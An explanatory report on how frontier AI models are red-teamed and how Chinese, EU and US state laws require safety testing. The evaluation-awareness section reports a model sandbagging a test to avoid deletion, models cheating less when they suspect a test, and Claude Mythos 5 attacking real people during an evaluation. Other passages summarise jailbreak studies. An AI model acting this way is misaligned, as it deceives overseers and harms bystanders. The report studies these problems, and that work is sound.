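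Safety training can also hide a model's abilities. If a model refuses every question about dangerous viruses, the testers learn nothing about what it knows, and that knowledge would matter if someone later found a way past the safeguards. Some developers therefore also test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which rarely refuses.

The recent experiment by Feffer and colleagues shows how much effort matters. The attacker's first drafts failed against the target models. About 17 per cent of the attacks succeeded after a program revised them, and the rates rose further when a stronger AI model took over as attacker. A team that stopped at the first drafts could have reported that all five models were safe. This experiment tested safeguards, however, and what testers miss is harder to measure for dangerous skills. Nobody knows the most a model can do, so testers usually discover that they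 missed something only when someone else gets more out of the model.

The EU's code of practice asks developers to use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods", suited to the model's expected use and to the abilities of people who might misuse it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what eight developers had disclosed about their methods for models released in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described at least some of theirs. OpenAI, for instance, gave its model 12 attempts at hacking challenges, while Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50 in its cybersecurity tests. The comparison lists "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Those five may have done the work without publishing it, but an outsider who reads that their models performed poorly on a dangerous task can't tell whether the model or the test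 was weak.

### When the model suspects a test

Models can also underperform on purpose. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the American think tank IAPS, describes one that worked out all the correct answers in a test but submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. To do this, a model has to recognise that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

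Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. The Chinese news service 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96 per cent of the runs of a pre-release alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Chow reported in June 2026, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months. The AI Security Institute published its latest findings on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

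The 96 per cent figure shows that the model considered the possibility of a test, not that it concluded it was in one or changed its behaviour. The figure also doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use, because that depends on how often it suspects a test while helping real customers. If it did so in 96 per cent of real conversations too, suspicion alone would give no reason to expect it to behave differently after release.

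The figure does weaken a clean result. A model might show no bad behaviour in 300 runs but consider in 288 of them that it could be in a test. If that suspicion could have improved its behaviour, only the other 12 runs show what it does when it suspects nothing, and 12 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of about 22 per cent. Even those 12 are doubtful, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS cites tests by the AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

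The evidence so far conflicts on whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The tests presented agents with warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in real use, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. A false description of the purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

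*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the more worrying effect in a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2. In an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, the model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57 per cent against 53). peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment. The result may also fit Hsu and Arnesen's better than it first appears to, because the added line revealed both that this was a test and what it measured.

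A developer could measure this effect for each model and publish it. In another LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic has not done so for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported signs of evaluation awareness connected to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. In cheema's reading, it gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much less to trust the clean results.

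Evaluators have less reason to discount bad behaviour in a test than good behaviour. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that doing so would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes its situation is not real. A developer that dismisses such a finding because "the model knew it was a test" assumes that the model can correctly tell when it is being tested.

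### Is it security theatre?

Sceptics can use these weaknesses to argue against relying on red-teaming at all. Feffer and another group of colleagues came close to this argument in their 2024 survey, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, which the 2026 study of instructions takes as its starting point. They found that red-teaming lacked structure and standards, and warned that presenting it as a remedy for every risk verged on "security theater", measures that reassure people without making them safer. The problem is worse when a company wants a clean result, because every weakness described above, including narrow instructions, English-only prompts and a tight computing budget, reduces the number of findings. A law that treated few findings as proof of safety would therefore favour the companies that tested least.

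This is a strong objection to using red-teaming to certify that a model is safe, but a much weaker one to using it to find faults. If a company finds that its chatbot will write a convincing bank scam and prevents it, the company has removed one route to harm, even if others remain. How much that helps depends on how hard the next-easiest route is. If fraudsters need only reword the request, the fix achieves almost nothing, but if they now need a week and some expertise, many will give up. The evidence that such fixes add up over time is suggestive at best. Gaikwad contrasts the 9.3 per cent rate found in other languages with the 79 per cent researchers measured on GPT-4 in late 2023, and thinks safety training since then may explain the fall. However, the two tests used different models and methods.

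Developers can also act on inconclusive tests. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies tested new models before release and couldn't rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The companies released them with additional safeguards.

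## What do present laws ask for in place of a standard?

When a company's tests are inconclusive, it can decide for itself whether extra safeguards are enough. A legislature that wants to constrain that decision has to write an enforceable duty without a recognised red-teaming standard to refer to. China has written its own test. The EU requires developers to use state-of-the-art methods, while California and New York require them to publish a safety framework and follow it. Illinois will also require an outside auditor from 2028, and the US federal government offers to test some models itself.

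### Method, outcome or management

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer describe three ways to regulate in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), which draws on the regulation of hazards such as contaminated food and industrial accidents. A regulator can prescribe a method, for instance by requiring every dairy to heat its milk to a given temperature. It can limit the outcome, such as the number of bacteria in the finished milk, and leave the method to the dairy. Or it can regulate management by requiring the dairy to work out where contamination could enter, write a plan to prevent it and follow the plan.

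In their analysis, a prescribed method suits an industry whose firms are similar, because one method will work for all of them. A limit on outcomes suits a harm that the regulator can measure easily. Management rules suit industries where firms differ and outcomes are hard to measure.

Foundation models fit that last description well. Developers build them differently and sell them for different uses, and an attack's success rate can range from 1 to 98 per cent depending on the number of tries. The worst harms may never have happened, so nobody can count them. But the drawback of a management rule is that an inspector can confirm that the dairy has a plan and follows it without learning whether the milk is clean.

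### China's fixed test

China's rules combine a prescribed method with a limit on outcomes. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003) in 2024. Companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public were to assess themselves against it, or hire someone to do so, and submit the report when they filed their service with the authorities. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) turned it into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, effective 1 November 2025. The standard is recommended, as the "T" indicates, but officials can use it when they handle filings.

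The provider writes the test questions. Its main bank must hold at least 2,000, cover every language and medium the service supports, and span 31 risks, including incitement to subvert state power, age discrimination and leaks of trade secrets. Each of the 17 risks about "socialist core values" or discrimination needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so the provider chooses the subject of the remaining 870. A second bank must hold at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and a third at least 500 that it should answer. The provider then draws random samples from these banks.

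| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks, as judged by people | 1,000 questions | 90% or more |
| Answers free of all 31 risks, as judged by keywords or classifier programs | 1,000 questions | 90% or more |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses 95% or more |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses 5% or less |

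The 2025 standard keeps the 90 per cent figure among its main requirements but puts the sample sizes and the refusal percentages in an appendix marked "for reference".

A provider can't pass this test by making its model refuse everything, because the model would then fail the last row of the table. The test also takes little labour. At two minutes an answer, one person could read 1,000 answers in about 33 hours, and the reader needn't be an expert in weapons or hacking.

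However, the pass mark is less demanding than it appears. The rule pools all 31 risks, so a model could fail all 50 questions on one risk in a bank of 2,000 and still expect to score 97.5 per cent. A model that refuses 93 per cent of the questions in a very large bank can also pass by luck, scoring 95 per cent or more on about one in ten random samples of 300. TC260 set no limit on the number of samples a provider may draw, and with five samples the chance that at least one would pass is about 40 per cent.

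A provider that writes its own test questions can make them easy. The tests do not specify repeated attempts or attackers who adapt to a refusal, so a model could pass them and still comply with a fraudster who spends an hour rewording a request. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, doubts that the authorities can enforce the text's stricter measures, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release models.

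The most important gap in China's rules is in the list of risks. The rules are detailed where ordinary staff can recognise a bad answer, but they set no pass mark for dangers that need specialists to assess. The 2024 document told providers to pay attention to malware, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that might deceive people or replicate itself, but it set no test for any of these, and none of them is among the 31 risks in either version.

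### The EU's moving target

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and this evaluation must include documented adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks.

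The article relies on standardised protocols that don't yet exist. Until a European standard is ready, a provider can use a code of practice to show that it complies. Signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory has to run a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. The assessment must cover at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Harmful manipulation might include scams on an industrial scale, but probably not fraud by one person with a free account.

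Besides the validity and elicitation requirements described earlier, Appendix 3 of the code requires developers to test their safeguards under attack, including jailbreaks and further training meant to remove the safeguards. Developers must test their safeguards in proportion to how much they rely on them. For example, a developer whose only reason for calling a model safe is that it refuses dangerous requests must test those refusals especially hard.

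The appendix also requires a testing team to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. As evidence, the code suggests a relevant doctorate, having developed a widely used test method, or three years' work in the field. The team needs enough time, computing power and engineering help, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. An inspector can check most of these conditions for a good test without knowing what the test should have found.

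The code sets no common limit on risk. Each signatory defines its own levels of systemic risk and its own criteria for which are acceptable, and must justify them. "State of the art" is also open to dispute. It has the advantage of rising as methods improve, without new legislation. But outsiders can identify it only if the leading developers disclose what they do, and most of those in the Future of Life Institute's comparison hadn't disclosed their elicitation methods. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, is better placed to identify it because signatories must give it their unredacted frameworks.

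### Two ways out of external testing

Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model as well as their own staff. There are two exemptions.

One provision covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For the risk in question, the developer must foresee no materially different way for harm to occur, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and there must be no known difference between the two that would materially increase the risk. A smaller or cheaper version might qualify, but a flagship model seldom will, because developers usually release one to beat its predecessor's scores.

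The exemption depends on the reference model, which need not have gone through the full assessment itself. A model that was on the market before the code appeared can qualify if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The "no known differences" condition is also easier to meet for a developer that hasn't looked hard for differences. But the code does require a wide safety margin for uncertainty, and if a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped.

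The other exemption applies when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This is sensible where evaluators are scarce, since a rule that nobody can obey would either stop releases or encourage companies to hire unqualified people. But the developer also writes the call, and if it offers a low fee, two weeks of access and a strict confidentiality agreement, it may attract nobody and then qualify for the exemption. The code doesn't specify how much more cautious a developer should be without the evaluation, so two developers in the same position could respond very differently.

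The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is too short for decisions and court rulings to have settled what "state of the art" requires, or how hard a developer must search for an evaluator before giving up.

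### California and New York: binding promises

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53*, which the governor approved in September 2025, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Because that threshold measures computing power rather than ability, a company that learns to train equally capable models more efficiently may fall outside it.

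The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the use of outside assessors, and the review of risk assessments before a release. When it deploys a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. The section doesn't mention red-teaming or prescribe any other test. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

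Suppose the company with the chatbot were large enough to fall under this law. It could promise that five specialists will spend 20 working days trying to get each new model to help with a biological weapon, and that the head of safety will read their report before release. If it then gave the specialists only three days, it would break the law. A rival could promise to "conduct testing as appropriate" and comply with almost no testing. Because the law penalises broken promises, a cautious lawyer would advise both companies to promise less.

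A developer can also rewrite its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. It could therefore relax a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change a few weeks later, though the summary it must publish at release might alert careful readers. Public criticism may deter this, and a company that has advertised its safety has a reputation to lose. The fine alone is a weak deterrent because it is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company the duty covers.

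New York now has much the same arrangement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces an earlier text that was stricter in several respects. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, the amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and delayed enforcement until January 2027. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. The act has a section on rulemaking, which may let New York add detail without a new statute.

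Neither state would make the company test its chatbot for the frauds in the earlier example. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) summarises California's definition of "catastrophic risk" as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. A £12 million loss that human fraudsters cause across thousands of victims meets none of these conditions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law follows the same pattern. This narrow scope means developers do not have to test for everything, but it leaves common, moderately serious harms to other laws.

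### Illinois adds an auditor

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies most of California's duties and adds an audit of whether developers fulfil them. It passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. The act takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit as having "no analog in California or New York law", though New York had passed a similar requirement and then removed it.

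Each year a large frontier developer must retain an outside body to audit its compliance with section 10 of the act. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have relevant competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. It may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking.

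The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviation and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act also protects whistleblowers, who may know of deviations that don't appear in the documents.

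An audit addresses one weakness of the Californian model, that outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has done what it promised. In the earlier example, the auditor would ask for the specialists' time sheets and discover that they had three days instead of 20. But she would have little to report about the rival that promised testing "as appropriate", and section 10 does not require her to test the model herself.

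### Federal testing by invitation

In the United States, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 instead directs several agencies to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains that the process will also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify. Developers may then give the government access to such a model 30 days before they plan to release it, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

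Few companies know as much about real attacks as government testers do, and developers will find it hard to train a model for a test they can't see. The arrangement also lets people who don't profit from the release choose the test.

Taking part is voluntary, however, and GovCIO's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers* reports that the government can't use the scheme to create licences, permits or preclearance. A developer can therefore decline the test, or take it, do badly and release the model anyway. The tests cover only hacking, so they provide no evidence about biological weapons or fraud. Secrecy also keeps customers and other researchers from learning much from the results. Earlier agreements gave NIST access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that they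 didn't provide for public transparency or include every frontier company.

### Starting with principles

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues consider how specific such duties should be. A principle might require that frontier models be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous abilities under a particular protocol. Rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they can become outdated or encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, but they depend on someone competent to judge whether a developer has applied them well. Schuett and colleagues therefore propose that governments begin with principles, supervise closely how developers apply them, and quickly build the regulator's expertise. Governments can then replace more of the principles with rules as knowledge improves.

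The EU comes closest to this sequence. Article 55 of the AI Act sets a broad duty, a code adds detail, formal standards are to follow, and a regulator receives the developers' documents. China began with rules, which has worked best for content that its officials already knew how to classify.

California adopted the broad duties without much of the supervision. Section 22757.12 requires developers to send a state office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, but doesn't require anyone to approve a developer's framework or judge whether it is good enough. Illinois adds some supervision through an auditor, but the auditor still works from the developer's own framework.

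The state laws leave room for standards to develop. California and Illinois both require a framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. If ISO finishes its red-teaming specification, developers will have to explain what they do with it. Illinois can also accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document in place of its own requirements, as long as the federal law or document includes equivalent audits.

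### "All liability and no standards"

Trade groups opposed SB 315 mainly because of its audit requirement. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Opposition Testimony*, Bos (2026) argued on behalf of the technology association NetChoice that the bill required companies to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards". The bill demanded "generally accepted auditing standards", but none existed for the safety of frontier models. Nobody licensed auditors for this work, and the bill didn't assign anyone to create the standards or the licences. A week later, in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request*, Bos (2026) asked the governor to reject the bill or at least remove the audit requirement.

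*SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), makes the same case, in places almost word for word, so the two letters aren't independent assessments of the market for auditors. CCIA warned of "process for process's sake". WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reported that the head of the Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, objected that companies would have to expose sensitive systems to untested auditors under a regime that was "all liability and no standards". In its *Letter to Senator Edly-Allen on SB 315*, CTA, another trade group, also complained that there were too few qualified auditors and no consensus on what they should apply.

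Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. Both already publish safety frameworks, so a law that requires their competitors to do the same may place relatively little extra burden on the two companies.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the trade groups' argument weak because companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare and the law itself will create demand for auditing expertise. The audit is also modest, since it checks whether a developer has followed its own published framework and doesn't assess the model's abilities or whether its safeguards are adequate.

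### Does the objection hold?

The trade groups are right that there are no recognised standards or accredited testers for judging whether a frontier model is safe, so no auditor could certify safety even if a law required it. SB 315 requires an audit of compliance, and accountants have a general standard for that kind of work, ISAE 3000. It covers assurance on matters other than past financial statements, and firms can apply it to subjects that have no specialised standard. It requires suitable criteria, which must be clear enough for different practitioners to reach reasonably consistent conclusions.

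Much of section 10 could meet that condition. An auditor can establish whether the company published its framework, reviewed it within the year and included test results in its report on a new model. Whether the rest meets the condition depends on how the company has worded its framework. A commitment to use five specialists for 20 days is a suitable criterion, but a commitment to act "as appropriate" is too vague to be one. The NYU centre concedes this and gives an example of wording that auditors can't use: "we may also solicit external expert input".

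The greater danger is therefore that the audit will be too easy. Bos makes a similar point in testimony, warning that the audit could become "theater", but blames vague terms in the statute. Some of the terms Bos criticises, including a ban on "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a definition of child safety risk, appear in neither the definitions nor section 10 of the text that the Senate had passed five days earlier. The later veto request omitted that complaint. "Meaningful human oversight" does appear in the act and is vague, but a company can make its own framework precise at any time.

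NetChoice's warning about start-ups is even weaker, because only companies with revenue above $500 million need an audit. Moving out of Illinois wouldn't necessarily exempt a large developer from the act's filing duty, which also covers those that only deploy a model there.

A shortage of auditors is a more serious concern. But Bengio and colleagues count only 12 companies with new or updated safety frameworks, which suggests demand for no more than about a dozen audits a year. An accounting firm can qualify if it has experience of hiring or contracting with the right experts. Those experts are scarce, and some may own shares in the companies they would audit, but staffing a dozen audits is much easier than accrediting a profession.

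The audit covers more than the company's promises, because section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer states that its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, the auditor may have to consider whether the developer's tests support that claim. She would then need to make a technical judgement for which no standard exists, and the act gives no guidance on how far she should go.

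Lead time alone will not produce a standard either. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that amendments moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. But ISO's red-teaming project was still at an early stage at the end of 2026, and the act doesn't make anyone responsible for writing an audit method. The NYU centre suggests that the state agency issue non-binding guidance. Without it, the first auditors, chosen and paid by the companies they audit, will set the standard through their own contracts.

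The extra year is still useful for practice. California already requires a framework from large developers, so auditors can try out their methods on real documents, and Levi and colleagues suggest that companies consider a trial audit before the duty begins. The first official report may arrive well after January 2028, because section 10 sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

CCIA wanted Illinois to study the question first, as Virginia and Connecticut have chosen to do. Virginia's study is meant to determine whether objective metrics exist and whether a state agency could license independent verifiers to assess AI systems against standards for preventing injury and damage, much like the private certifiers in California's SB 813. Licensing such verifiers is far more ambitious than requiring a compliance audit, so the reasons for caution about it don't necessarily apply to SB 315. There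 would also be few auditors to study as long as nobody has to hire one. Illinois could have met most of the objection by keeping the audit and requiring frameworks to state who will test for each danger, for how long and with what access.

| Law | Form of duty | Who owes it | Testing owed | Who sets the acceptable level | Main way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Fixed test | Providers of generative AI to the public | Samples of 1,000 and 300 questions | The standard, at 90%, 95% and 5% | Easy questions; no test for weapons or hacking |
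| EU, Article 55 and code of practice | State-of-the-art process | Providers of models with systemic risk | Evaluation and adversarial testing, with outside evaluators unless exempt | The developer, with reasons | Disputes over "state of the art"; generous use of exemptions |
| California, SB 53, and New York, RAISE Act | Own framework, published and binding | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Whatever the framework promises | The developer | Vague promises |
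| Illinois, SB 315 | Own framework plus annual audit from 2028 | As in California | Whatever the framework promises | The developer | A clean audit of a weak framework |
| US, Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary government testing | Nobody; developers of covered models may take part | Classified tests of hacking ability | The government sets the threshold for coverage, with no pass mark for release | Developers decline, or release despite a poor result |

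## How can testing be done well with few experts and little money?

An auditor can check a developer's records, but someone still has to attack the model to test it, and few people can do that well for the most serious risks. If a law requires more testing than those people can do, developers will either delay their releases or run poor tests.

### Who can test, and at what price

The ten members of the international network of government institutes have very unequal resources. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion. It tested more than 30 advanced models in about two years. Its American counterpart within NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had an operating budget of $15 million, according to IFP, a think tank that wants CAISI to grow. FedScoop's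 *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write the centre into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year. Many other governments lack the technical understanding to police AI at all, as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) noted in May.

Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research add some capacity. But no official register lists them, so regulators will find it hard to dispute a developer's claim that it found no qualified evaluator and therefore qualifies for the EU code's exemption.

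Computing alone can be expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one research group spent about $40,000 to run AI agents built on nine models through nine benchmarks once. Eight runs, enough to show how reliable the agents are, would cost about $320,000. Spending more doesn't always produce a better score. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 to run scored 40 per cent, while another that cost $171 scored 42 per cent.

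Those prices are for benchmarks, which need few people to run once they are written. Red-teaming adds wages. If five specialists spend the EU code's 20 business days on one threat model, they use 100 expert-days. At a hypothetical rate of £1,000 a day, that costs £100,000 before any retest.

### Skills that rarely meet in one person

Testing whether a model would help with biological weapons requires someone who can tell a workable laboratory step from a plausible mistake, someone who can get past the model's safeguards, and someone who knows that 300 attempts without a harmful answer prove little. Each skill takes years to learn, and training in one seldom includes the others. A virologist working alone may give up after a few refusals, and a skilled jailbreaker may obtain a fluent protocol without noticing that it would fail.

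Some weapons-related tests draw on classified information, which further limits who can run them. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues caution against exaggerating this problem in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* Much of the work on biological risk needs no security clearance, since testers can examine how well a model explains or troubleshoots laboratory methods.

Language skills are also in short supply. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) cites a Chinese-language test set that exposed weaknesses English sets had missed. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* reports that several companies pledged at a 2026 summit in India to improve multilingual testing. They will still need native speakers to check the results.

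A company can save its experts' time by giving each of them only the work that nobody else can do. Suppose a jailbreaker collects 400 answers about viruses and sets aside 360 obvious refusals. At five minutes an answer, a virologist can judge the other 40 in a little over three hours, instead of 33 hours for all 400. She should also read a random sample of the 360, in case the jailbreaker missed something.

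### The strain on readers

Reading harmful material all day can damage people's health. The clearest evidence comes from related jobs. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American content moderators who said the work had caused post-traumatic stress and other conditions. In 2023 TIME magazine interviewed four Kenyan workers who had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI build a filter, and all four described lasting psychological harm. There is much less evidence about red-teamers, but their work may be harder in one respect, because they have to invent the abuse as well as read the answers.

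Automation may reduce the strain on human reviewers by less than it reduces their hours. If a program filters out the routine refusals, reviewers spend their reading time on the worst and most ambiguous answers.

Employers can limit how much distressing material testers read each day, rotate staff, let testers decline subjects and pay for counselling. A realistic budget has to account for these measures. Reading the 1,000 answers in China's test would take one person about 33 hours, which is just over four full working days, or more than eight days with a limit of four hours a day.

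### Start from the decision

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) listed the question of what evaluators should prioritise as one of the international network's open questions. INESIA, France's institute for AI evaluation and security, published an answer later that year. According to AISI's summary, evaluators should first establish what decision their work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. They should then run light tests to learn where deeper ones are worthwhile, and state the limitations in their report.

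This advice can rule out a lot of work. If the chatbot company has already decided to block requests for messages that impersonate banks, another week spent proving that the unprotected chatbot writes them can't affect the decision. Testers could instead spend that week attacking the new block, since the results could still change the decision.

Regulators face a similar choice when they decide which tests to require. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) presents research, written partly by the EU's AI Office, on how to get useful information about risk without an excessive burden. *Science Policy Forum Paper*, from the AI security company Irregular, whose chief executive is a co-author, describes a three-step check of whether a required evaluation is proportionate. An evaluation that provides no meaningful information about risk fails the check immediately. The burdens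 considered include computing, staff effort and disruption to a release.

In 2024 AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* set out how light and deep tests could fit together:

| Tier | Work involved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with quality checks and a report |
| Standard | Hand-tuned elicitation, new attacks, some expert red-teaming | 1–2 weeks |
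| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes with an uplift study | Several weeks |

A worrying or surprising result in one tier triggers testing in the next. AISI described the scheme as an ideal it was still working towards, and listed as an open question how well lower-tier results predict higher-tier ones.

Evaluators can often make the light tier very cheap. Hugging Face cites research in which a benchmark of fixed questions ranked models almost identically after researchers cut its computing cost by a factor of 100 to 200. For agents, which take many steps on each task, the best comparable saving was a factor of 2 to 3.5. However, these studies tested whether a smaller benchmark still ranks models in the right order. A hundred questions may be enough for that but far too few to reveal a failure that occurs once in 1,000 tries.

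Light tests can also make a dangerous model look weak. AISI found that tests with a fixed computing budget can systematically underestimate what agents can do, especially newer ones. Some tests now need hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported the institute's July warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

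A team can check for this problem by giving the model ten times the budget on only a few tasks and seeing whether it solves more of them. If it does, the original low-budget result understates the model's ability, and the team should not use it to dismiss a severe danger.

### What programs find and what people find

Expert red-teamers at AISI usually tested each scenario only once. A single test has a 90% chance of missing a weakness that appears in one session out of ten, but software can repeat the session cheaply.

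The largest comparison of people and programs comes from Dreadnode, a company that sells red-teaming software. It runs a website where people try to trick protected chatbots into revealing secrets. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users who automated at least part of their attack on a challenge eventually solved it 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for those who worked by hand.

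Persistence explains much of the programs' success. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. One program failed 613 times to get private data out of a chatbot before a slightly misspelled request worked. A person extracted a secret from another chatbot in 12 tries by turning the request into a riddle. Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes and successful automated ones 11.6. (Mulla and colleagues put the difference at 5.2 times, but their medians imply nearly eight.)

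The gap in success rates may exaggerate the value of automation. Users chose their own methods, and those who could write an attack program were probably more skilled. Mulla and colleagues also had to infer from the logs who had used a program. Their initial rules labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so the rules themselves created part of the difference in persistence. However, users tended to automate the harder challenges, which should have lowered the programs' average success rate.

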